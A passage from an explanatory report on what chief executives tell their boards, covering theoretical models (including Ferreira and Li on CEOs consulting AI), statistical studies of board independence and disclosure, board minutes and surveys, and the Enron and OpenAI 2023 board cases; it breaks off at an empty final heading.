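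- **Directors may be unable to check the evidence.** The conversation then becomes cheap talk again.
- **Directors may not know what they are missing.** In Adams and Ferreira's model, no version of the chief executive's signal is worse news than another. Directors who hear nothing know that something is missing, but not what to assume.

A board can address the first of these, for example by requiring a customer survey for every large acquisition and checking who carried it out. The chief executive can then no longer pretend that there isn't one. Being able to observe more would make the chief executive more candid, even though the directors might never find the hidden result themselves.

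A tougher board may also encourage a chief executive to gather evidence. Baldenius and colleagues describe a 2012 model by Doron Levit in which the chief executive must work to obtain information and can then withhold it. An antagonistic board can make the chief executive work harder to obtain it. Aghion and Tirole's result is the opposite, probably because their principal approves the agent's proposal when the principal knows nothing, whereas a sceptical board may refuse to approve anything without evidence.

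Gregor and Michaeli (2022), an earlier version of the research on chief executives who shape what information the company collects, concludes that when a project is novel, only directors biased strongly enough against approval can limit this behaviour. The same directors reject too many ordinary projects. Expertise also improves the reports directors receive, even if they never use it to investigate, according to a summary of the research in UCLA Anderson Review. Experienced directors could analyse an acquisition themselves, so the chief executive gives them a report just accurate enough that they choose not to.

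### Chief executives who can ask an AI instead

Daniel Ferreira, co-author of the friendly-board theory, has since extended it to chief executives who use AI. Ferreira and Li treat AI as a private adviser to the chief executive in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2025, revised August 2026). The board still oversees a person, and they study what that person tells the board when they can get help elsewhere.

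In the model, the chief executive finds a deal and tries to assess it. Without AI, they have a one-in-two chance of getting it right. They then check their work, and if it is wrong, they can ask the board for help. Asking reveals that they failed, and a chief executive who has failed once has only a one-in-three chance of solving the next problem alone, compared with one in two for a newcomer. A tough board therefore replaces any chief executive who asks for help, while a weak board never does. Not asking is a good sign in this model, because able chief executives don't need help.

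Shareholders choose π, the probability that the board will turn out to be tough. The chief executive asks for help only if

π ≤ pw/B

where p is the chance that directors solve the problem, w is the bonus for a successful deal and B is the value of keeping the job. In Ferreira and Li's illustration, p is 0.6, w is 0.04 and B is 0.048. The toughest board that the chief executive will still consult then has π = 0.5, and shareholders choose exactly that.

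#### AI as a substitute for advice

Now give the chief executive an AI that can solve a fraction κ (kappa) of the problems that defeat them. Consulting it is almost free, and the board can't see it happen. The condition becomes

π ≤ (p − κ)w/B

With κ = 0.2, the board's advantage over the AI is only 0.4. At the old bonus, the chief executive would consult a board only if π were at most 0.33. Shareholders also cut the bonus, because a chief executive in less danger of dismissal needs less pay to keep looking for deals. The lower bonus makes good advice less valuable to the chief executive, and π ends up at 0.28.

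With this friendlier board, the chief executive still takes every difficult deal to the directors instead of the AI. Ferreira and Li write that the distortion "arises from AI's availability, not its use." If shareholders kept the old board and the old bonus, the chief executive would be tempted to hide the failure and ask the AI. Shareholders prevent that by accepting a board that more often keeps a weak chief executive. The chief executive gains nothing overall, because lower pay offsets the extra job security.

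The argument applies only while directors give better advice than the AI. Once the AI's advice is at least as good as theirs (κ ≥ p), the chief executive has no reason to consult them.

#### AI as an aid to skill

AI can also make the chief executive better at the job. Suppose it raises their chance of assessing a deal correctly from one half to two thirds, but cannot solve problems alone. Searching for deals then succeeds more often, so a smaller bonus is enough to motivate the search. The smaller bonus again gives the chief executive less reason to ask for help, and π falls to about 0.38. With both kinds of AI, it falls to 0.23.

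Both kinds of AI lead to friendlier boards, but in Ferreira and Li's illustration, AI as a substitute reduces the company's profit by about 0.1%, while AI as an aid to skill raises it by about 9%. The sizes mean little, because Ferreira and Li chose these numbers to draw their charts, not to describe real companies. But a friendlier board is clearly not proof that AI has harmed shareholders.

#### Giving the board AI as well

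Directors gain nothing from an AI that solves problems on its own, because they already solve them better. An AI that improves the directors' own advice does help, because the chief executive then has more to gain by consulting them, but only if the improvement is large.

If AI also raises the directors' success rate from 60% to 80% in the case with κ = 0.2, their advantage over the chief executive's AI returns to 0.6, but the bonus is still lower than before. The chief executive would consult a board with π up to 0.42, down from 0.5. Restoring the limit to 0.5 would take a success rate of 92%. If AI also improved the chief executive's own skill as above, the limit would be only 0.45 even if directors solved every problem. Equal improvements on both sides therefore still lead to a friendlier board. AI leads to a tougher board only if it improves directors' advice sufficiently more than it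 helps the chief executive.

AI might also help directors discover the chief executive's failure for themselves. Ferreira and Li find that this does not change the chief executive's willingness to tell them, because the directors offer the same help and pose the same threat of dismissal however they learn of the problem. The result assumes that the board treats a chief executive caught hiding a problem no worse than one who admits it. Ferreira and Li accept that disclosure would be easier to obtain if concealment could be proved and the contract penalized it. They leave this out because they think strategic problems are too complex for a contract to describe in advance.

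#### How far to trust the result

The case for a friendly board also depends on a limit on severance pay. Without the limit, shareholders could compensate a chief executive for losing the job. They could then choose a fully independent board whenever they would gain more from replacing a weak chief executive than the job was worth to that person. Ferreira and Li defend the limit by pointing to American tax rules, which heavily penalise very large severance payments.

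The assumption that asking for help marks a chief executive as weak is harder to defend. In Adams's Swedish survey, chief executives and their deputies tended to agree that they often ask directors for advice. If able chief executives also ask, directors learn much less about ability from a request, and fear of dismissal should matter less.

Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people with access to AI advice largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions, were right less often and felt more confident. This supports the idea that AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance. But the experimenters attribute the change to people deciding more readily that they know enough, which is a different cause from fear of losing a job.

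### What happens when scrutiny rises

The models disagree partly because their boards become stricter in different ways.

| Model | What becomes stricter | What the board learns | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and Ferreira | The board takes over decisions more readily | Nothing from the chief executive above a threshold | The chief executive values control, and directors' advice is imperfect |
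| Aghion and Tirole | The principal investigates more and overrules more | Less, because the agent looks less hard and may share less | Nobody knows the right answer in advance |
| Burkart and colleagues | Shareholders control managers more tightly | Not modelled directly; managers show less initiative | Managers expect the control before they act |
| Baldenius and colleagues | Directors become less friendly | The same or less from the chief executive, the same or more from their own work | How well informed the chief executive is |
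| Milgrom | Directors treat silence as bad news | Nearly everything | Directors know the evidence exists and can check it |
| Gregor and Michaeli | Directors become more sceptical of novel projects | More accurate reports | Directors are sceptical enough, at the price of rejecting some good ordinary projects |
| Ferreira and Li | The board is more likely to dismiss a chief executive who asks for help | Less above a threshold, which AI lowers | Asking for help signals weakness, and severance pay is limited |

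## Statistical studies of board independence and disclosure

To find out whether chief executives tell tougher boards less, a researcher would need to know what each chief executive knew, what the directors already knew, and what the chief executive told them. Financial databases cover thousands of companies but contain none of this information, so economists have looked for things they can measure that should change when managers become more or less open.

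### What researchers measure instead

Most studies measure what investors know, often starting with the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which a dealer buys a share and the price at which the dealer sells it. Suppose a dealer buys the pump company's shares at $19.98 and sells them at $20.02. The four cents cover the dealer's costs and also protect the dealer against customers who know something the dealer doesn't. Researchers can estimate how much of the gap is for this protection by measuring how far unexpected orders move the price. When that part shrinks, investors are probably more equally informed.

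Researchers also count the profit forecasts that managers publish and the analysts who follow the company, and check how far the analysts agree.

These measures don't record conversations between chief executives and boards, but Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, give a reason to use them. They expect managers to hide from directors any fact that could hurt the managers, so directors have to push for public disclosures, which auditors, regulators and analysts check. Publishing a profit forecast also makes the internal budget behind it more believable, because misleading investors has serious consequences.

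But this argument assumes that managers withhold information from the board, which is the problem the friendly-board theory describes. If directors respond by demanding more public disclosure, the spread may narrow without the chief executive telling them about dinner with the competitor's founder.

### Why companies' own choices get in the way

Outsiders can understand a company that makes one kind of pump more easily than one developing a dozen experimental drugs, so the pump company may appoint more independent directors. A researcher comparing the two would then find the more independent board at the more transparent company, even if its directors had done nothing to make it transparent. The same pattern could also arise because the directors insisted on clearer accounts, or because managers published more to attract good directors.

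Adams and Ferreira's model also implies that comparing companies can hide the effect of board independence. If shareholders choose each board to suit its chief executive, a fully independent board at one company and a friendly board at another may both hear everything from their chief executives. The comparison would show no link between independence and candor, yet forcing a fully independent board on the second company would make its chief executive stop sharing information.

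A convincing test needs companies whose boards became more independent for reasons unrelated to their own circumstances. New regulations come closest to providing them.

### Companies that had to add independent directors

After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq introduced rules in 2003 that required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Most had to comply by October 2004. Armstrong and colleagues compared 1,849 companies in 2000, before the scandals, with the same companies in 2004.

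Of these companies, 1,396 already had an independent majority in 2000, and their average share of independent directors rose from 72% to 74%. At the other 453, the average rose from 40% to 58%.

Some companies added more independent directors than the rules demanded, perhaps because they were becoming more open anyway. Armstrong and colleagues therefore calculated the smallest change each board needed to comply with the rules. A board with two independent directors out of five needed one more, or 20% of its seats, while a board with eight out of twenty needed three more, or 15%. They used this minimum to predict how much each board would change, then tested whether companies with larger predicted changes became more transparent. They also allowed for differences in industry, size, age, debt, share price and several other characteristics.

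Companies that had to change raised their share of independent directors by an average of 18 percentage points, which reduced the information component of the spread by about 6.3%. This effect is modest compared with the fall of roughly two-thirds over the same four years at companies that already complied, which happened partly because the exchanges began quoting share prices in cents instead of fractions. The effect of independent directors held when Armstrong and colleagues ranked companies against each other each month, so the change in price quotation is less likely to explain it.

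Managers also published forecasts more often. Armstrong and colleagues found weaker evidence that these forecasts became more precise and that more analysts followed the company. They found no clear change in how well reported earnings matched cash flows, in the number of shareholders or in the fees paid to auditors.

#### A check against exempt companies

The other requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 might have made companies more transparent even if their boards had not changed. Companies with a controlling owner had to follow much of that law but were exempt from the rule requiring a majority of independent directors. Armstrong and colleagues matched 328 of these companies with similar ones that were not exempt. The information component fell by about 6.7% more at the companies subject to the rule, and their analyst coverage rose more.

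This supports their explanation, but the size of the effect is puzzling. Companies subject to the rule raised their share of independent directors by only three percentage points more than exempt companies did. At the rate found in the main test, that increase should reduce the information component by about 1%. Chance, or some other difference between companies with and without a controlling owner, probably accounts for part of the gap between this estimate and the observed effect.

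#### Where the effect was weaker

Forecasts improved mainly at companies where managers had less power to resist. Companies that had to make bigger changes published more frequent and more precise forecasts if directors and officers owned less than 20% of the shares, but showed no clear improvement if they owned more. There was also no clear improvement where an unusually large share of the independent directors had joined under the current chief executive, although Armstrong and colleagues had appointment dates for only about 55% of companies and estimated the rest. In both comparisons, the difference was clearer for precision than for frequency, and the spread showed no reliable difference.

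Directors are likely to be friendlier to a chief executive who got them their seats than to one who arrived after they did. Public forecasts therefore improved most where the board was probably least friendly to the chief executive.

The spread, by contrast, narrowed at companies whose audit committees had not been fully independent in 2000, and hardly changed at the others. Sarbanes-Oxley separately required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors. Armstrong and colleagues think that companies making both changes had to become more transparent to satisfy their new directors. But the audit committee alone may have produced some of the effect. Its members deal directly with the auditors, so strengthening it lets the board observe more without making the board more willing to overrule the chief executive.

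How companies complied also mattered. Spreads narrowed at the 308 companies that kept their boards the same size or enlarged them, which added two independent directors on average. Spreads didn't narrow at the 145 that shrank their boards, mostly by removing executives and directors with ties to the company. Perhaps new directors demand information, while removing executives takes away people who have it. But the companies chose how to comply, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

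#### What the result means for the friendly-board theory

Armstrong and colleagues found that when companies were forced to make their boards more independent, investors on average ended up better informed. They had considered the possibility that managers who lost control of the board might withhold information, or steer the company into projects that only those managers understood. If tougher boards were always told less, the companies should have become more secretive.

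This result is compatible with the theory, in which chief executives who care little about control confide even in a fully independent board. Also, the exchange rules changed directors' formal ties but may not have made directors more willing to overrule a chief executive.

The timing is also hard to interpret. More of the improvement came between 2000 and 2002 than between 2002 and 2004, although the exchanges proposed their rules only in the second half of 2002. Among companies that complied late, analyst coverage and the quality of accounts seem to have improved before their boards changed. Managers may have been making the company easier to understand so that outsiders would agree to join the board. They may also have been trying to reassure investors after Enron. Armstrong and colleagues warn that this part of their evidence doesn't show cause and effect, because companies chose when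 to comply.

### Evidence that points both ways

The result does not depend entirely on the 2003 rules. *The Effect of Board Independence on Information Asymmetry* (Goh, Lee and colleagues, 2016) studied 10,744 company-years between 1997 and 2006. It measured information asymmetry by the bid-ask spread and by an estimate of the probability that a trade comes from someone with private information. Both were lower at companies with more independent boards. For an increase of 18 percentage points in the share of independent directors, the basic estimates imply a spread about 4% narrower and a probability of informed trading about 2% lower.

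To separate cause from effect, Goh and colleagues used two measures of how easily a company could recruit independent directors: the share of its directors who also sat on other, unusually independent boards, and the number of outside directors in the state where it had its headquarters. Companies with better access to independent directors had more of them, and their investors seemed more equally informed.

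This method is less convincing than studying a rule that companies had to obey. A state with many directors also has many companies, and perhaps more analysts who can visit them easily, so its companies might be more transparent whoever sat on their boards. The analysts matter because Goh and colleagues attribute between a third and a half of the total effect to published forecasts and analyst coverage, and more than half of that portion to coverage alone. If analysts prefer companies with independent boards and do their own research, investors can become better informed without managers becoming more open.

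Elbadry and colleagues (2015) also linked independent and more active boards to narrower spreads. *Board independence and information asymmetry*, which compares family firms with other companies in the S&P 500 share index, reports a similar relationship that is stronger in family firms.

#### Studies of sticky costs

Smith, Meier and Alam (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Does institutional ownership affect information sharing with independent board members?* One of their measures is the stickiness of overhead costs such as administration and sales staff. Costs are sticky if they fall less when sales drop than they rise when sales grow. For example, the pump company's overheads are sticky if they rise by 6% when sales grow by 10% but fall by only 3% when sales shrink by 10%.

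Sticky costs may be a sign of private knowledge. A chief executive who knows that a large order is coming might keep the whole sales team through a bad quarter, which would puzzle anyone who didn't know about the order. But the chief executive might also keep the team out of loyalty, because they want to run a large company, or because redundancy payments are expensive. Sticky costs are therefore a very indirect guide to what directors know.

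Smith and colleagues found that as boards became more independent, the information gap narrowed inside the company but widened between the company and outsiders. Taken at face value, this means managers told independent directors more and investors less. That contradicts both Armstrong and colleagues' finding on investors and the idea that independent boards hear less. *Boards of Directors Independence and Information Asymmetry*, an earlier paper by Smith and the same two colleagues, reported only that information gaps grow with independence. The contrary evidence thus comes from one team, whose two accounts differ on what happens inside the company.

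Different measures can explain only part of the conflict, because Smith and colleagues also used the bid-ask spread. The whole spread also covers dealers' other costs, but Armstrong and colleagues isolated the part that reflects unequal information.

Ownership may explain more of the difference between the studies' results. Smith and colleagues found that the pattern weakened or reversed at companies with more institutional investors, such as pension funds. These investors can press managers for information and are less likely to accept a vague answer. The companies that Goh and colleagues studied had an average market value of $7.8 billion, and large companies tend to have many institutional shareholders. A sample with more small companies that investors monitor less closely could produce the opposite average result.

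Companies' choice of boards could matter here too. A company in trouble might appoint independent directors to reassure investors and also say less in public on its lawyers' advice. Independence and secrecy would then rise together although neither caused the other. The exchange rules make this explanation much less likely for Armstrong and colleagues' result, so theirs is the best evidence, but only about investors.

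### The price of a tough board and the benefit of a friendly one

Other researchers study company performance rather than who knows what. If chief executives confide less in tough boards, those boards should give worse advice, and the harm should appear in the decisions that most need advice.

*The costs of intense board monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) classed a board as an intense monitor if a majority of its independent directors sat on at least two of its committees for audit, executive pay and director nominations. Chief executives of companies with such boards were more likely to lose their jobs after poor results and received less excess pay, and the companies manipulated earnings less. But these companies also made worse acquisitions and innovated less. On balance they seemed to be worth less, especially where operations were complex or growth depended on acquisitions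 or new products.

The pattern fits the friendly-board theory, but it is evidence only about outcomes and doesn't show whether chief executives withheld information. Directors who sit on two committees have less time to think about strategy, so their advice could get worse even if the chief executive told them everything. Committee work is also mostly checking accounts and setting pay, not overruling the chief executive.

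Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, in *When are outside directors effective?* (2010), had a better way of separating cause from effect. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they studied companies that regulation had forced to add outside directors, in this case through audit committee requirements. Companies did better after adding outsiders if information about the business was easy to obtain, and worse if it was hard to obtain. The measures of how easy it was were the number of analysts following a company, how closely their forecasts of its profits agreed, and how accurate those forecasts were.

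This is strong evidence that independent directors need information to be useful, but it does not show that chief executives withheld any. If the pump company bought a laboratory that designs experimental materials, even a completely honest chief executive might be unable to explain it to the outside directors in an afternoon.

If managers of hard-to-understand companies had responded to independent directors by hiding more, investors there should have gained less from the 2003 rules. Armstrong and colleagues' data allow a rough check of this. The team used a different measure of how hard it is to get information about a company, based on characteristics such as size, research spending and share-price swings, and found that the spread narrowed at least as much where information was hard to get. Such companies may therefore have performed poorly after adding outsiders more because they are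 hard to understand than because their managers became more secretive, although neither team observed what managers told their boards.

#### Friends on the board

In *Costs and benefits of friendly boards during mergers and acquisitions* (2015), Breno Schmidt used social ties between chief executives and directors as a sign of a friendly board, and judged acquisitions by how the buyer's share price reacted to the announcement. Buyers with friendly boards did better when the board's advice was likely to be valuable, and worse when shareholders had more need for the board to monitor management.

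This comes close to the tradeoff in the theory. A friend on the board who knows the pump industry could help the chief executive negotiate a better price for the competitor, but might also approve a purchase made mainly so that the chief executive can run a larger company. Kang, Liu, Low and Zhang, in *Friendly boards and innovation* (2018), found a similar benefit in research, where companies whose chief executives had social ties to their directors were more innovative.

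Both studies measure outcomes, which could have several explanations. A chief executive may tell friends on the board more, as the theory proposes, but friends may also understand each other better or be more patient when a research project fails. Companies also do not appoint friendly directors at random. A successful chief executive may have more freedom to bring friends onto the board, and would probably have made good acquisitions without them.

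### What directors' share trades reveal

Share trades are more direct evidence of what directors know. American law requires directors and executives to report when they buy or sell their own company's shares. If independent directors know much less than executives, their purchases should be less profitable.

Ravina and Sapienza's *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (2010) examined reported trades from 1986 to 2003. Shares bought by executives beat the market by an average of 12.1% over the next 180 trading days. Shares bought by independent directors at the same companies did 2.1 percentage points worse. Independent directors also sold profitably ahead of bad news, so they seem to be well informed in bad times as well as good ones.

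This does not prove that managers told them, because a director with long experience in an industry might judge the company well without being told. Trades also do not reflect everything executives know, because the law forbids trading on important secrets and many companies restrict when insiders can trade. In an average year, only about half of the independent directors at these companies traded.

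The gap disappeared at companies where shareholders had the strongest rights to challenge managers. Where those rights were weakest, executives' purchases beat the market by 21%, and independent directors fell furthest behind. One might expect the opposite if security made executives more candid. But the index Ravina and Sapienza used is based on takeover defences and limits on shareholders' votes, which protect a chief executive from outsiders and reveal little about whether the directors are friendly.

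Members of audit committees earned returns about 1.9 percentage points higher than other independent directors at the same company over the longest period. Seeing more of the company's accounts apparently leaves directors better informed, which again suggests that how much directors can see and how ready they are to overrule management have different effects.

#### Committees without executives

*Death by committee?* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2021) comes closer to testing whether changes in a board's authority affect what its directors know. It studies committees made up entirely of outside directors, whose meetings rose from 25% of all director meetings in 1996 to 45% in 2010. When such a committee takes over a decision, executives lose their formal say in it. Aghion and Tirole's work suggests that executives may then withhold or slant information to influence the outcome.

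In a 2016 draft covering more than 30,000 company-years, researchers measured how far outside directors met separately from executives. They cited the friendly-board theory as one basis for the test. An increase in separation of one standard deviation reduced the share-price reaction to outside directors' purchases by 0.36 percentage points over two days, and those purchases also did worse over the following six months. Purchases by inside directors showed the opposite pattern. It seems that outside directors knew less when they met apart from executives, while executives kept their information advantage.

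Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing disclosure to the board, but executives may not have concealed anything. For example, the head of sales might mention a worried customer at a full board meeting because somebody asks about next year's orders. If the same directors instead spend that morning in a committee without any executives, nobody in the room knows about the customer. Inviting the head of sales could fix that problem, but it would do little about deliberate silence.

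The researchers also found worse outcomes. According to their summary of the published study, a typical increase in separate meetings was associated with a 0.72% weaker market reaction to acquisitions. The increase in committee work around the time of Sarbanes-Oxley was associated with a 2.49% fall in company value when they measured that work by the number of meetings, but only a 0.45% fall when they measured it by the responsibilities companies assigned to committees. Because the estimates differ so much between measures, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

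#### Recent work on when directors learn things

*Outside Directors’ Insider Trading Around Board Meetings* (2025) uses companies' regular meeting schedules to study the timing of directors' trades. Outside directors' purchases were larger and more profitable in the days just before a board meeting than at other times. Inside directors, who have private information all year, showed no such pattern.

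The board pack is a likely source of the advantage, which would mean that directors get information from management that investors don't yet have. The profits also depended on news that the company later announced. Because the comparison is between calendar periods, it shows that outside directors learn something from management around meetings, but it doesn't show whether a friendlier board would learn more.

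In *Aligned Trading and Corporate Misgovernance*, Yang and her co-researchers identified years in which independent directors and the chief executive both sold unusual amounts of stock. They interpret this as a sign that the directors and the chief executive were sharing information. The following year, the same directors were more likely to overpay the chief executive and less likely to dismiss one who performed badly.

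That is close to the friendly board described in the theory, but these directors used what they knew to sell their own shares. Shareholders don't benefit from a chief executive's candor with the board if directors use the information only for their own trading.

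## What boardroom records, corporate failures and court rulings show

Share prices and directors' trades give only indirect evidence of what managers tell their boards. Few companies let outsiders find out what is said in the boardroom, so the more direct evidence comes from a small number of board minutes, surveys of directors, and the investigations and lawsuits that follow a disaster.

### What board minutes record

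In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied the minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. An NBER summary of the same title puts the number of companies at nine and reports 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009. The figures below come from the 2011 working paper. The study appeared in a journal two years later.

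Directors saw only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed. They asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues, took some initiative on 8.1%, and disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3%. But they did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach classify 67% of the issues as supervisory and conclude that boards mostly supervise managers and seldom run the business. But a board can supervise just by listening to a report. The 3.3% is closer to what Adams and Ferreira mean by monitoring.

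The rate of disagreement may be this low because the proposals were good or the directors were friendly. Chief executives may also drop a proposal, or settle the argument by telephone, once they see that the board will refuse. In that case, the threat of a veto has a large effect that the minutes don't record.

A more basic limit of minutes as evidence of candor is that they show what directors asked but not what managers left out. If the pump company's chief executive doesn't tell the board that the competitor's largest customer is worried, the minutes will record a presentation, a short discussion and a vote in favour, much as they would if the customer weren't worried.

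### What directors say about their information

Directors can at least say whether they feel well informed. *The inner workings of the board* (De Haas, Ferreira and Kirchmaier, 2020) reports a survey of outside directors in 27 emerging markets, from Poland to Mongolia. (Ferreira also co-wrote the friendly-board theory.) The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development had nominated all of them to represent it on the boards of companies it partly owned. The bank sent out 246 questionnaires in 2011 and got 130 back.

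About a third of those who answered the question said they did not get enough information to do their job properly. Board papers arrived five days before a meeting on average, but some directors received them on the day. Managers set all or part of the agenda at 48% of the companies.

The survey also shows that directors had few ways to learn about the company except through its top executives. Only 29% of boards had their outside directors meet without management at least once a year, and 35% of directors felt that their board did not know the second tier of managers well. The pump company's head of sales is in that second tier and might also have heard about the customer, but a board is unlikely to think of calling a manager it has never met.

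Of the directors who answered, 69% had voted against a proposal at least once. De Haas and colleagues contrast this with the Israeli minutes, which contain little dissent. The findings conflict less than they appear to, because the first is a share of directors who have ever dissented and the second is a share of issues. A director who opposed 3.3% of proposals at random would have a 69% chance of having opposed at least one after 35 votes, and a board could easily take that many votes in a year or two.

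One result appears to support the friendly-board theory, but the evidence is weak. As the financial crisis spread between 2007 and 2009, boards scrutinized management more closely, meeting more often and for longer, while directors rated their information as less sufficient. Only 41 directors answered for both years, they were recalling events from up to four years earlier, and the decline in their ratings is small enough to be chance. A crisis also makes a company harder to understand, even for its managers, which could explain the lower ratings.

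The Russian data are weak evidence for the opposite. Directors there were more likely than average to have voted against proposals, yet they had the best information of any region by De Haas and colleagues' measure. The comparison includes only 19 Russian companies.

The survey's main finding is that directors who felt local law gave them enough power voted against proposals less often, and their boards were more likely to make the final decision on strategy. De Haas and colleagues suggest that a credible threat of going to court lets directors be less confrontational. If so, how often a board overrules its managers is a poor guide to its power, and a researcher who took frequent dissent as a sign of a tough board could rank weaker boards above stronger ones.

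### The use of an outsider's ignorance

The information gap may also be somewhat useful. Niamh Brennan, Collette Kirwan and John Redmond (2016), in *Accountability processes in boardrooms*, call it a necessary condition for an effective board. Much of what managers know is tacit knowledge that they have never put into words. An outside director who lacks it has to ask, and the managers then have to explain things they had taken for granted.

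A director new to the pump industry might ask why anyone buys from the competitor. The managers might say that the competitor's pumps fit one customer's older machines, and realise while answering that the customer is about to replace those machines. Nobody was hiding anything, and a director who knew the industry as well as the managers might never have asked.

This argument is theoretical, and it depends on managers trying to answer honestly and directors knowing enough to notice a weak answer. Still, it explains why a board that knew everything its managers know would not necessarily be better, since it would have lost the outsider's view that makes its advice worth having.

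### Why failures are a biased sample

After a company collapses, investigators can compel testimony and read years of email to learn what managers knew and when, which they could not learn from minutes or surveys. But they don't investigate companies where the chief executive told the board about a customer, the board advised a lower price and the deal went well.

Studying only failed companies makes it easy to blame the wrong thing. Suppose 800 of 1,000 companies have friendly boards, the other 200 have tough ones, and 1% of each group fail. Eight of the ten official reports will describe a friendly board, even though friendliness made no difference. Hindsight adds to the problem, because a sentence on page 140 of a board pack looks like a warning only to someone who knows what happened next. Failures can therefore show how facts fail to reach a board, but not which kind of board is better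 informed on average.

### Enron

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001. In February 2002, a committee of its board, led by the law school dean William Powers, reported on what had happened. In July, a US Senate subcommittee published *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*, for which its staff interviewed 13 directors.

In 1999, Enron's board allowed the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to run two investment partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with the company. Fastow would be on both sides of the deals, so the directors had to set aside the company's code of conduct. They knew the danger, so they required the chief accounting officer and chief risk officer to review each deal, and board committees to review the deals once a year. According to the Powers committee, dealings with the partnerships helped Enron overstate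 its profits by almost $1 billion in little more than a year.

#### What the directors did not know

Enron's managers kept important facts from the board. The directors did not know how much money Fastow was making, or that one of his subordinates had an interest in another partnership that dealt with Enron. They also were not told, in early 2001, that managers had reworked a group of failing hedges to avoid reporting a loss.

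But Enron's directors had plenty of other warnings. The company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, told the audit committee in early 1999 that some of Enron's accounting was high-risk and that others might disagree with it. The directors approved the partnerships anyway. The Senate subcommittee concluded that the board had knowingly allowed high-risk accounting, while the directors maintained that managers and advisers had misled them. Both accounts can be true, since the board knew about the conflict of interest but not how Fastow used it.

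#### Whether they asked

Enron's directors did not press hard to learn how much Fastow had earned. In 2000, Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the board's compensation committee, asked an Enron pay official for the outside income of all senior officers. He did not name Fastow because he wanted to avoid gossip. He never received the information and did not follow up. In October 2001, after newspaper reports about the partnerships, LeMaistre and another director telephoned Fastow and asked him directly. He told them he had made about $45 million. The company removed him from his post the next day.

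In March 2000, Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, had already complained to its president, Jeffrey Skilling, that Fastow's double role put McMahon's staff in an impossible position when they negotiated with the partnerships. Skilling remembered the conversation as being about McMahon's pay. Whoever is right, the complaint did not reach the board. McMahon soon moved to another job in the company, and other employees could have seen the move as a punishment for complaining.

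#### Whether a different board would have learned more

A friendlier board would probably have learned nothing more. Executives are more candid with a friendly board only if they want its advice, and Fastow had no use for advice about his own profits. Enron's directors approved almost everything he proposed, and he still told them very little.

A board more willing to refuse proposals could have prevented the damage at Enron by rejecting the partnerships in 1999, but it could have done so without finding anything out. Enron's directors were not in the habit of checking. For example, they believed that Skilling also approved the deals, but his signature is missing from many of the approval forms that had a space for it. They could have discovered this by asking for the forms. More observability would have helped, even though the managers had strong reasons to resist it.

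### OpenAI in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Boards rarely cite a lack of candor when they fire a chief executive, so the case is especially relevant here. But OpenAI was unusual in that a nonprofit controlled it, and the directors answered to the nonprofit's mission rather than to shareholders. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI (Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

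#### What the directors say they were not told

Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. OpenAI has said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it.

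The journalist Keach Hagey described one of the safety disputes in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025. In late 2022, Altman told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, an employee stopped a director in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and said that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval.

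The board did ask questions at least some of the time, and a request for documents produced a clear answer where a conversation had not. It is harder to plan for hallway conversations like the one that revealed the test in India, which management had not mentioned during six hours with the board.

#### What Sutskever's testimony added

In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors. The memo accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever sent it by email that disappears after it is read. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the matter go away.

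Sutskever also said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors had left earlier in 2023.

This part of the testimony shows a gap in the friendly-board theory, which covers only what chief executives themselves tell the board. Their subordinates also know a great deal, but they take a serious risk if they report the boss to directors who may side with the boss. A friendly board might therefore hear more from the chief executive and less from everyone else. Sutskever is one witness, and he helped vote Altman out, but his reason for waiting is easy to believe.

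The testimony also weakens the board's case. Most of the evidence in the memo came from one other executive, chief technology officer Mira Murati. Sutskever said he had believed what she told him and had not checked some of it with the people involved. He later thought he had relied too much on secondhand knowledge, and described the board's process as rushed.

#### Altman's side

Altman has said he strongly disagrees with Toner's recollection. OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research preview of technology that outside developers could already use, and almost nobody expected it to become so popular. On that view, not announcing it to the board was a much smaller omission. In March 2024, Altman apologised for how he had dealt with a director he believed was harming the company.

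The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion and trust between it and Altman had broken down, but his conduct did not require his removal. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and had given Altman no chance to answer their concerns. It found that the dismissal did not arise from worries about product safety, the company's finances or statements to investors.

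Altman was chief executive again within five days of the dismissal, after more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not sustain the decision.

#### Whether a different board would have learned more

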